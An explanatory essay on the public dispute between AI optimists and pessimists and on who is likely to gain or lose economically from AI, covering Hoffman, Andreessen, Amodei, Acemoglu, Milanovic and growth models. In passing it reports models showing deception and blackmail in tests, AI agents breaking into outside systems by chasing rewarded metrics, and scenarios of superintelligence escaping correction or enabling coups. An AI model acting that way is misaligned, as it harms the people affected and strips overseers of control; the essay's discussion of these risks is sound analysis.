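# AI optimists, AI pessimists, and who is likely to gain or lose from AI

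## The camps in the dispute and the terms it uses

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, people have argued in public over what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to living standards, jobs and humanity's chances of survival. The press often presents this as a quarrel between optimists who expect abundance and pessimists who expect catastrophe. Prospect interpreted the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 as a clash between the two, and Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) said the debate was still usually framed as a choice between utopia and apocalypse. Other writers think AI's main effects in the coming years will be distributional, meaning that it will change who receives income, wealth and power, whatever it does to the total.

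### Hoffman's four camps

A popular set of labels comes from Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the professional network LinkedIn. Hoffman used them in *Superagency*, a book written with the technology journalist Greg Beato and published in January 2025. He has a stake in the matter, since he sits on Microsoft's board, invested early in OpenAI and has co-founded AI companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), the transcript of a public talk, Hoffman described the camps roughly like this:

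- Doomers think the machines are coming for us and want to do everything possible to stop AI.
- Gloomers think AI will arrive whatever anyone does, because so many companies and countries are building it, and that it will turn out badly, with a lot of job loss.
- Zoomers think the technology is great and want as much of it as possible, as fast as possible.
- Bloomers also want to go fast, but want people to manage the risks on the way.

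Hoffman is a bloomer. As an example of what faster AI development would bring, he describes a medical assistant on every smartphone that is better than today's average family doctor and costs under $5 an hour to run. He worries most about the transition. He credits the printing press with making modern science possible, but notes that nearly a century of religious war followed it.

Accounts of the gloomers differ. Knowledge at Wharton, reporting on another of Hoffman's appearances, says they predict an inevitable march toward job loss and human displacement, which matches what he told the Council. According to a reader's summary of Hoffman and Beato's *Superagency* (2025), gloomers think talk of extinction distracts from nearer harms such as job loss, disinformation and bias. Grindlinger (2025), in *Doomers, Bloomers, and Zoomers*, describes skeptics who want strict regulation but stop short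 of rejecting AI, and Kirkus Reviews, in its review of *Superagency*, also says they favor official oversight. The book's introduction, published separately as *What Could Possibly Go Right?*, lists common fears about AI, including mass job displacement and a tiny elite capturing any benefits, but does not assign them to camps.

One person can hold the prediction, the complaint and the policy preference together, but plenty of people will hold only one of them. Someone might expect mass job loss and also think regulation useless. The one survey that counts the camps, McKinsey's *From doom to zoom in AI*, classed 4% of 3,002 US employees as doomers, 37% as gloomers, 39% as bloomers and 20% as zoomers in October and November 2024. It defines a gloomer as someone who thinks generative AI needs close monitoring and control above all else, and a doomer as someone who thinks it will not align with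 human values however companies deploy it. The survey therefore does not show that 37% of employees expect job loss or that 4% expect extinction. Hoffman's spoken definition of a gloomer, a person who expects job loss and social harm, is more useful because economic data can help test it.

### The optimists' argument

The best-known zoomer is Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He published two long essays in 2023, *Why AI Will Save the World* in June and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October. He argues that human intelligence produced nearly all of our rise in living standards, so a technology that adds to intelligence should improve almost everything, from medicine to the arts.

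According to Daily Maverick, Andreessen argues that AI will lower production costs and therefore prices, leaving people with more money to spend, and that the resulting rise in demand will increase investment and then employment. In an interview that Fortune (2023) reported in July, he compared the fall in prices to "giving consumers a raise". He also described an ideal case in which the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything humans can, spread across the population. US growth could then reach 100% a year, he said, compared with about 1.5% at the time. At that rate, the economy would be about a thousand times larger after ten years.

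According to Fortune's (2023) account of the June essay, Andreessen expects the makers of the technology to cut prices until everyone can afford it. He does not think new technology itself widens inequality, and he worries more about legal barriers that keep it out of most industries. Daily Maverick, otherwise friendly to the essay, found the part on inequality less convincing than the part on jobs.

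This chain of reasoning has two gaps. First, falling prices let more people use a product without giving them a share of the company that sells it. Second, new demand raises employment only if firms hire people to meet it. In Andreessen's own ideal case AI can do anything humans can, so firms could meet the demand with more AI. Cheap goods would then help people who still had an income, but the chain includes no source for that income.

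Andreessen's firm repeated the case in May 2026 with examples from history. Fortune (2026) reported that the firm's David George appealed to the Jevons paradox, the observation that an economy may use more of a powerful input in total when it gets cheaper. Cheap fossil fuels put whalers out of business, but they also led to plastics. The economist Torsten Slok made a similar point about Microsoft Excel, which made financial analysis available to far more businesses without reducing the need for accountants. These are fair precedents for a tool that does part of a job, but it is less clear that they apply to AI that does all of it.

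Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written a more careful version in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks what would happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. By this he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

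Amodei does not think such a system would transform the world overnight. He borrows the economic concept of marginal returns, meaning how much one more unit of an input adds while the other inputs stay fixed. An air force with no spare planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, the speed of physical experiments, missing data, chaotic systems, the laws of physics, and human institutions such as the rules on clinical trials limit what extra intelligence can add. He still thinks the returns in biology are high. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often many years after they first became possible. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial system behind the gene-editing method CRISPR for 25 years before anyone repurposed it. He infers that more talent could raise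 the rate of discovery tenfold or more, though he presents this as an educated guess and it rests on the history of one science.

Amodei is much less sure than Andreessen that the gains from AI will be shared. He writes that he is less confident that AI can address inequality than that it can invent things, because economies depend so heavily on human constraints. He expects markets in rich countries to bring down the cost of new treatments and voters there to demand access to them. He treats wealth inequality as a separate and harder problem.

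### The pessimists' argument

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and the widely cited researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement contains no argument or probability, which helps explain how people who disagree about much else could sign it.

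The argument itself has several steps. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, reconstruct them from the writings of people who hold the view:

1. Developers can build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every domain, and may do so soon. AI systems that carry out AI research would speed up the last stretch.
2. Developers will get there before they have solved the alignment problem, the technical problem of making a system act in accordance with its operators' goals.
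3. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would out-plan any human attempt to stop or correct it, so nobody could undo the mistake.
4. Most goals take energy, computing equipment and other resources. Sooner or later the system would divert those resources from human use, and people would not survive that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the argument most bluntly in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that engineers grow modern AI systems through training rather than designing them part by part, so no one can precisely choose a system's goals. Internet of Bugs' *AI Doomer Doublethink*, a hostile summary, highlights their comparison with the Aztecs, who did not grasp what the Spanish ships meant until it was too late. It also covers the argument's policy conclusion, that governments must make it illegal to build superintelligence.

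Most of the expert disagreement is about alignment. Amadori and colleagues point out that many leaders of AI companies accept that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could defeat human control. Unlike the pessimists, these leaders think someone will find a reliable way to control it in time.

Amodei has also criticized a common argument for the pessimists' expectation. The argument holds that a system trained to pursue many different goals will learn that gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and will keep seeking power after training. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei replies that this mistakes a vague conceptual argument for proof. It assumes that an AI model pursues one narrow goal single-mindedly, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they train on. Amodei disputes that the danger is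 inevitable, but he does not conclude that it is small. Models have already shown deception and blackmail in tests, and he thinks some fraction of such odd behavior could become coherent and destructive as the systems grow stronger.

The pessimists need no theory of how gains are shared, because extinction would be the same loss for everyone, shareholders and laid-off clerks included. Distribution does matter in a slower scenario that Amadori and colleagues describe, in which people gradually hand over control as AI systems replace them in economic, political and social roles. Workers and voters would then lose their influence well before humanity as a whole lost control.

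### Where the labels fail

Many of the people who get called doomers did not choose the name, although Hoffman says that doomers did. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, objected that few of those who raise safety concerns say that humanity is doomed. He wrote that nobody calls a supporter of utilities regulation an "electricity doomer", although an unregulated power market would cause a lot of deaths. He was just as doubtful about the label "optimist", because he thought most people on that side do not believe that superintelligence is coming and discuss AI as they would discuss crypto or social media. He called them normalizers. If he is right, much of the quarrel between "optimists" and "doomers" is about how powerful AI will become, and the two labels hide this.

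The labels fit the people who run AI companies least well. Amodei rejects the word doomer and warns against "doomerism", yet he wrote in 2026 that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. A 2024 Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*, quotes him as putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% and saying that otherwise things will go "really, really great". Altman signed the extinction statement but also thinks that AI will probably be great. When the column appeared, OpenAI had limited its new video tool, Sora, to selected creators, researchers and testers so that they could look for harms first. Srinivas Narayanan, a vice president of engineering at OpenAI, said of the doomer view that he just did not know.

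Researchers who built the technology have voiced the fear more strongly. According to Axios, Ilya Sutskever, a pioneering scientist at OpenAI, came to fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and Hinton, one of Google's AI leaders for ten years, warns that it could control and destroy us within our lifetimes. Neither "zoomer" nor "doomer", as Hoffman defines them, describes someone who helps build a technology and also fears it could end humanity.

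A person can consistently hold both the hope and the fear, because both follow from the belief that AI will be enormously powerful. Axios noted in 2024 that this belief also flatters the people who build AI, since it puts their work at the center of the universe. That does not show that the belief is false, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

Other writers divide the field differently. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, studied manifestos and found three groups: people who stress existential risk, accelerationists, and critical scholars who stress present harms rooted in systemic inequality. Amadori and colleagues divide it into three doctrines. "Extinction" is the argument set out above. "Dominance" holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will keep control of it and gain overwhelming military and economic power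 over everyone else. "Replacement" holds that AI will take over some or most human tasks while leaving the basic structure of economies and states in place. Its supporters range from very hopeful to very gloomy, so people who agree about what AI can do may still disagree about whether most people will like the result.

### Three questions in one dispute

Much of the confusion goes away if one asks separately how capable AI will become, what that will do to total output and to human survival, and who will get the result. The positions described so far then look like this:

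| Position | How capable AI becomes | Output and survival | Who gets the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Able to do anything humans can, in the ideal case | Extremely fast growth | Everyone, through falling prices |
| Amodei | Smarter than Nobel winners in most fields | Very large gains, with a real risk of catastrophe | Open, and dependent on policy and effort |
| Extinction doctrine | Far beyond all humans | Humanity dies out or permanently loses control | No one |
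| Dominance doctrine | Far beyond all humans | Humanity survives under the control of the winner | Whoever builds it first |
| Replacement doctrine | Able to do some or most human tasks | Economies and states continue | Disputed among supporters |
| Gloomers | Able to displace many workers | Humanity survives, with social harm | Many workers lose |

Whether humanity survives AI, how much the economy grows and who gains are separate questions. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses a case in which humanity survives and growth is spectacular, but the distribution of wealth is bleak. If AI does all the work, including founding companies, no one can get ahead by working. If everyone also has equally good AI investment advice and earns the same rate of return, growth alone would not close the gap between rich and poor. A person who starts with a hundred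 times as much wealth as a neighbor would still have a hundred times as much years later. This assumes that both save at the same rate and that governments do not redistribute wealth, and either assumption could fail.

### Economic terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. GDP growth is its percentage rise from one year to the next, usually adjusted for inflation. An economy doubles in about 35 years at 2% annual growth and in about seven years at 10%. Productivity usually means output per hour of work.

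The labor share is the fraction of national income that workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits. The capital share is the rest, which goes to the owners of companies, land, buildings and machines. Average pay per hour equals productivity multiplied by the labor share. If the labor share drops, pay can grow more slowly than productivity, or even fall while productivity rises.

Take an economy with an output of 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI raises output to 150 with no change in hours worked.

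| Labor share afterwards | Workers receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (no change) | 90 | 60 |
| 40% | 60 | 90 |
| 30% | 45 | 105 |

With a labor share of 40%, workers earn exactly as much as before, although the economy is 50% larger. If the share is below 40%, they earn less than they did at the start.

The mean is the total divided by the number of people, and the median is the amount the person in the middle receives. If five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, both the mean and the median are 40. If the top earner's income then rises from 60 to 260, the mean doubles to 80 and the median stays at 40. GDP per person is a mean, so it can grow quickly while the person in the middle gains nothing.

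### Four levels of distribution

People who ask who gains from AI may be asking about any of four divisions, and a country can become more equal on one while becoming less equal on another.

The division among workers concerns how AI affects pay and jobs across occupations, skill levels and ages. AI can raise pay for people whose work it extends and lower it for people whose work it replaces, without changing the share of income that goes to workers overall. Hoffman expects AI to amplify the work of lawyers, doctors and bankers as it already does for programmers, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expects modest gains in output and gives more weight to who wins and loses.

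The labor share measures how income is divided between workers and owners, which discussions of access often overlook. Hoffman told his Wharton audience that an Uber driver carries the same smartphone as Bill Gates, and he expects AI to spread in a similar way, with some unevenness. He may well be right about the phone, but the driver does not own the company that made it. The labor share could fall even if everyone had a cheap AI assistant.

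Another division is between countries. Amodei puts GDP per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest. He describes a dream scenario in which developing countries grow 20% a year, which he thinks would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present GDP per person in five to ten years. It would probably take closer to ten, since 20% annual growth in income per person would turn $2,000 into about $5,000 after five years and about $12,400 after ten, which is close to China's level. He also concedes that automation may make development harder for countries that have not yet industrialized.

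Political power is the remaining level, and money does not measure it well. A government could pay every citizen a generous income out of AI profits and still give them no say in how anyone uses the technology or whether the payments continue. Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI favors democracy, since it could improve propaganda and surveillance for any government that wants them. Amadori and colleagues mention the possibility of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system overrides the political and military authorities, even in a democracy that has just won the race to build it. Schneier on Security (2023) described the AI debate as partly a contest over control, resources and accountability.

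## The case that AI's near-term effects are mainly about who gains and who loses

The claim that AI's main effects over the next ten years or so will be distributional can mean at least three things:

- On the size reading, the shifts between groups are large compared with the change in the total.
- On the policy reading, laws and taxes can change the split more than they can change the total.
- On the likelihood reading, neither explosive growth (roughly ten times today's rate or more) nor an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent loss of human control) is likely within the period.

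Different evidence bears on each of them.

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The labor share or relative pay moves a lot while output grows slowly | Fast growth raises pay in nearly every group |
| Policy | Countries with the same technology and different laws get similar output but very different splits | The split moves the same way everywhere, whatever governments do |
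| Likelihood | Forecasts, market prices and technical trends leave little chance of either extreme before a stated date | AI systems soon become able to do nearly all work, or escape human control |

The claim that AI's near-term effects are mainly about who gains and who loses is easiest to defend if AI adds little to output. Suppose workers receive 60 out of an output of 100. If AI adds 1.5% to output, workers are worse off if their share falls from 60% to 59%. If AI doubles output, their share has to fall below 30% before they are worse off.

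A person can accept one reading and reject another. Someone who expects explosive growth may still think that governments should concentrate on how the gains and losses are divided, because the growth will come anyway. If AI turns out to do very little, the likelihood reading will be true, but there may be no large shifts between groups.

### Who makes the argument

Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2024, comes closest to holding all three. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that about 80% of the discussion of AI is "brainless", meaning speculative or close to fiction. He would rather talk about displaced workers, inequality and growing corporate power. He expects AI to add only 1% to 1.5% to GDP in the near term. He also thinks the biggest AI companies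 are a nearly perfect example of what he calls extractive institutions, which concentrate power at the top and take value from everyone else.

Acemoglu's July 2026 essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, explains why he expects slow change. According to a Chinese version, Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he thinks AI will fully replace less than 5% of work over the next decade. One of his examples is speech recognition, which worked well but spread slowly. Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already 95% accurate in 1997, but consumers got almost nothing out of it for twenty years because of company takeovers, a poor fit with the market and compatibility problems. The example applies less well to AI systems that write software, because they can help solve their own compatibility problems.

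Acemoglu's forecast and his fears do not fit together very well. He told Lichtenberg that in the past there were revolutions wherever 30% or 40% of new graduates could not find jobs. But AI that can take over only 5% of work is unlikely to leave that many graduates unemployed. Acemoglu seems aware of this, since he said that big companies should hope he is right about AI's limits. His worry about corporate power fits his forecast better, because a few companies can gain a lot of influence over regulators and public debate before AI does much for output.

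Acemoglu also thinks that companies are building the wrong kind of AI. He would prefer systems that let workers do things they could not do before, such as a tool that helps teachers predict where students will have difficulty. He proposes four policies: equal tax rates on labor and capital, subsidies for demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising, and markets in which experts can sell high-quality data. If a government taxes wages more heavily than machines, a company can save money by replacing a worker with a machine that is no better at the job. Acemoglu expects AI that supports workers to raise productivity as well as protect jobs. His view is therefore not quite the policy reading, because he thinks the same choices affect both the total gains and how they are divided.

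In October 2026 Acemoglu posted seven questions about AI on Twitter, and the economist Joshua Gans answered them, collecting both sides in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026). Acemoglu began by asking whether the problem is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence". AI agents had recently broken into outside computer systems, and he suspected they did what their training rewarded, following metrics that no one could fully specify. He also asked whose objectives AI should serve, since the leaders of AI companies have different interests from American workers or people in the developing world.

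Gans agrees that this matters, because someone always chooses what a system will optimize, and so the judgments of a few people at AI companies affect everyone who uses it. But he points out that an AI system could be both superintelligent and distorted, which is what AI safety researchers have traditionally worried about. So Acemoglu and the pessimists disagree more about how capable AI will be when it fails than about how it will fail.

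Acemoglu proposes keeping AI inside safe domains and treating it more like a human-made pathogen than an everyday tool. Gans replies that this would leave experimentation to a few people and would probably have ruled out his own start-up, though he admits that having the start-up makes him biased. A safety rule can also affect who gets to use AI and profit from it.

Acemoglu also finds it hard to reconcile two claims made to the public in a democratic society, that AI will transform every part of life and that experts should decide its direction. He is not convinced by the arguments he lists for leaving it to experts, which are that voters are polarized, the subject is too complex for most people, competition keeps the companies in line, and their leaders are ethical enough to trust. On polarization, for example, he replies that people can overcome it and that big challenges sometimes bring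 societies together.

Branko Milanovic, an economist known for his work on global inequality, makes a narrower prediction, that AI will increase income inequality. In *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI* (2026), he expects AI to raise the amount of capital per worker without reducing the profit rate enough to offset it. Capital's share of income would then rise, and because shareholders are mostly well-off, so would income inequality. He also complains that many articles mix up every possible effect of AI, and he separates economic writing on jobs and the capital share from political writing on the ideology of the industry's founders and philosophical writing on whether AI could replace humanity.

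The capital share equals the profit rate multiplied by the ratio of capital to output, so at a constant profit rate, the share rises only if capital grows faster than output. More capital per worker does not guarantee that, because output per worker may grow just as fast, and then wages would keep up with profits.

Milanovic describes three remedies. A guaranteed minimum income would support people who lose their jobs, though he thinks it could cause psychological and social problems. Governments could also give every citizen shares in the top AI companies but bar them from selling the shares. Or they could nationalize the companies and pay the profits to citizens through a public fund. The last two would distribute income in similar ways, but only nationalization would give the state control of the companies. Although Milanovic treats extinction as the subject of a separate literature, he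 thinks the case for nationalization gets stronger the more one believes that AI could cause a catastrophe.

The broadest support for taking distribution seriously came in July 2026, when more than 200 economists, executives and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organized it, according to their announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories included Hoffman and ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) counted nearly 2,000 signatories within days.

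PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders and Economists Call for AI Guardrails to Protect Workers* quotes the letter as saying that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. The letter mentions large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards, and calls for institutions that steer AI to complement people. This is hard to reconcile with the likelihood reading, because the signatories treat an enormous change as a real possibility within a decade. It fits the policy reading better. Agrawal said in the announcement that whether AI raises living standards broadly or concentrates wealth "is not predetermined".

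The words "may" and "could" also let people with very different forecasts sign, including Acemoglu, so the signatures don't show how many economists expect large job losses. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), quoting the newsletter Platformer, mentions a Wall Street Journal survey from a month earlier in which eight of 16 leading economists expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains.

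### The optimists' denials

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, thinks that fears about inequality are at best vastly overstated. ITIF's *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality* responds to several of these fears, starting with the idea that a few AI companies will capture most of the gains. ITIF imagines GDP growing from $27 trillion to $100 trillion by 2050 and ridicules the idea that three or four companies would take more than $75 trillion a year. It argues that AI companies will have to compete for customers and that there will still be carmakers, hotels and insurers.

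That is a good argument against a monopoly, but it does little to rule out a higher capital share, because gains at carmakers, hotels and insurers can also go to shareholders. Suppose the labor share fell from 60% to 40% in ITIF's example, with no monopoly. Workers' income would rise from about $16 trillion to $40 trillion, and owners' income from about $11 trillion to $60 trillion. Workers would be much better off, but the economy would be much less equal.

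ITIF also denies that AI will do every job. It says that robots, however capable, will not do the work of undertakers, kindergarten teachers, plumbers, nurses and others. It offers no evidence for this. Even if it is right, people who lose office jobs could compete for the remaining jobs and push down wages in them.

The think tank ITIF's best argument concerns well-paid professionals. If AI eliminated half of the jobs in law, consulting and psychiatry, there would be fewer high earners, and everyone else would pay less for their services. That could well reduce inequality among workers, but it would also be a big distributional change, with those professionals as the losers. ITIF also says that inequality comes mostly from the enormous incomes of people such as star athletes and hedge fund managers, and that AI won't change this. But owners of large stakes in AI companies are also at the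 very top, and success in AI would make them richer. ITIF's formula for AI's effect is G × (1 + p) = G1, where G is output, p is productivity growth and G1 is output afterwards. It gives the size of the economy but has no term for how income is distributed.

In *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, Andreessen's firm, a16z, accuses the pessimists of the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so that any work a machine does is lost to people. The firm's main precedent is farming. The share of American workers who farmed fell from about a third in the early 20th century to about 2% in 2017, but farm output nearly tripled and the workers moved to factories, shops, offices and hospitals. The firm also gives figures for the spreadsheet example, saying the US lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts.

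The amount of work is not fixed, and anyone who thinks that more AI must mean fewer jobs should take the history seriously. But someone can accept this and still fear job losses. If an AI system can do an hour of analysis for $5, employers would have no reason to pay a person $30 an hour for the same thing, even if demand for analysis grew tenfold. By contrast, the tractor still needed a driver, and farmhands could learn jobs that no machine could do.

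The historical evidence also covers totals better than it covers the people who lost their jobs. For instance, a16z reports that travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, while their average weekly pay rose from 87% to 99% of the overall average. Some of that rise may have come from lower-paid agents leaving. The firm infers that the agents who left found other work, because overall employment, adjusted for aging, has hardly changed, but that does not show what they earned. A reader commenting on the essay objects that the transitions it cites took 20 to 50 years.

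In its essay, a16z concedes that some roles will disappear and that there will be painful transitions. It sums up recent research as showing little net change in jobs, with some movement between jobs and tasks. In response to the fear that a few people will become fantastically rich, a16z argues that they will have to spend their money somewhere, which creates service jobs. This may keep people employed, but their income would then depend on what the rich choose to buy.

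### The pessimists' reply

People worried about extinction can accept much of the argument about distribution and still say that it gets the priorities wrong. The worse and less reversible a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be to justify trying to prevent it, so even a small chance of extinction could outweigh a large shift in income.

In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses risk, objects that today's harms are not evidence about how likely extinction is. Someone who wants to set extinction aside has to argue that the chance is tiny, or that we can do nothing useful about it yet. Pessimists have to make their case too, since people can imagine endless disasters and cannot prepare for all of them.

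The pessimists also question what "near term" means. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) say that estimates of AI's economic effects differ so much largely because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence and most economists do not. The low estimates assume the abilities of recent models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They also note that between 2020 and April 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, an online prediction platform, moved from 2062 to 2032. If the 2032 forecast is right, the ten years from 2026 would include several years with such a system.

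AI would not transform the economy at once. According to a16z, about 5% of American factories powered their machines with electricity around 1900, and electricity did not supply almost 80% of manufacturing power until 1930. Korinek expects AI to move faster, and said in the announcement of the economists' letter that societies may get only a few years to adapt. The claim that AI's near-term effects will probably be mainly about who gains and who loses therefore depends on slow adoption as well as on limits to the technology. A forecast based on the models of 2023 doesn't support either assumption.

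### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the gloomers' complaint about distraction with three online survey experiments. They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

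They gave some participants five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing would be similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how big its impact would be.

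The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines. The adjusted P value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1, five-point | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3, five-point | +0.25 | 0.01 |
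| | 3, ten-point | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1, five-point | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3, five-point | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3, ten-point | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2, ten-point | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3, ten-point | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2, ten-point | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3, ten-point | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. They did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms, and in the first study they increased that worry. Only the drop of 0.42 in the second study points clearly toward distraction, but it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in every group of the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more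 likely to do so.

*worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a post by someone who takes extinction seriously, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far. A person can worry about extinction and present harms at the same time more easily than a newspaper can give both front-page coverage or a legislature can pass bills on both. The experiments measured people's survey answers after they read a few headlines. They did not test whether years of talk about extinction have taken time or money away from work on present harms.

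### How lost income could become lost power

The two concerns may also be parts of one problem. Hinton, who fears that AI could destroy us, also expects rich people to use it to replace workers. O'Neill and colleagues quote him as saying, "It will make a few people much richer and most people poorer." He blames the economic system for this, not the technology.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues connected lost work to a permanent loss of human control in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a version for a machine learning conference, contains the same argument, which goes roughly like this:

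1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part in them, for example as workers.
2. As AI replaces human labor and thought, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them.
3. Voting and consumer choice, which people use to control institutions directly, become weaker too.
4. Economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn shape the economy, so losses in one area add to losses in the others until people cannot reverse them.

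Companies and governments can bring this about just by continuing to choose the cheaper or more effective option, without any AI system plotting against anyone.

Oil states provide some evidence for the second step. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI with states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. These states earn most of their income from oil rather than from their citizens' work, so they have less reason to look after their citizens. The paper exaggerates in saying that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty, since Saudi Arabia is a rich country. But Saudi Arabia may be the more relevant warning, because its government pays for generous public services and gives citizens almost no say in national politics. Norway also earns a lot from oil and has remained a democracy,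 though it was one long before it found the oil. Its example suggests that a government can stop depending on its citizens' labor without taking away their rights, at least if strong institutions come first.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, answers the gradual disempowerment argument by saying that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People would keep those powers on paper, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that their votes would no longer change much. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a stronger objection, that the most convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. If so, gradual disempowerment adds little to two dangers we already knew about, though the concentration of power is itself a distributional outcome of the most extreme kind.

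Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Their account includes feedback that makes each loss worse, but none that would slow the process. In practice, people organize, governments change course, and countries adopt technology at different speeds. Jedlička thinks the fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology itself arrives. This agrees with Acemoglu's warning about unemployed graduates, though he also stresses that revolutions are unpredictable and depend on repression and redistribution.

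Resistance would probably work better early on. Workers can strike while employers still need them, but a strike does little harm to an employer once AI already does the strikers' work. The token-tax paper makes a similar point about governments, and recommends that legislatures pass such taxes before AI revenue removes their incentive to do so.

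## Economic models of growth and of the split between workers and owners

Economists have modeled how much AI will add to output and how much of it workers will receive, and their results vary widely. AI raises US productivity by less than 1% in ten years in one model, while income becomes infinite before 2060 in another. The models differ mainly in how many tasks AI can take over, whether it also speeds up research, and how much the remaining tasks limit growth.

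### Hulten's rule and the small estimates

The small estimates use a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In simplified form:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. The share measures tasks by how much the economy spends on them, so even a very large improvement in a task adds little if the task is a small part of spending. For example, if bookkeeping accounts for 5% of all costs and AI makes it 20% cheaper, the economy can produce about 1% more with the same resources.

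Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the rule to the United States over ten years:

1. About 20% of labor tasks, weighted by wages, are open to AI.
2. Firms could profitably use AI for 23% of those. For the rest, it would cost more than it saved.
3. Where firms do use it, AI saves 27% of labor costs, which comes to 14.4% of total costs.

Multiplying 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 gives about 0.0066, a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade. With the extra investment that AI would attract, GDP rises by 0.93% to 1.16%, or by about 1.5% at most. Acemoglu then lowers the productivity figure to 0.53% because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. He expects AI to help less with tasks where success depends on context and there is no clear outcome to learn from.

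These inputs all come from early evidence. The 27% is the average of two experiments from 2023, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision, a different technology from chatbots. Acemoglu also leaves out AI's effect on science because he thought it unlikely that AI would produce large scientific advances within ten years. His result is a reasonable estimate of the effect of 2023's AI if firms adopted it gradually, but a poor estimate of the effect of AI that keeps improving.

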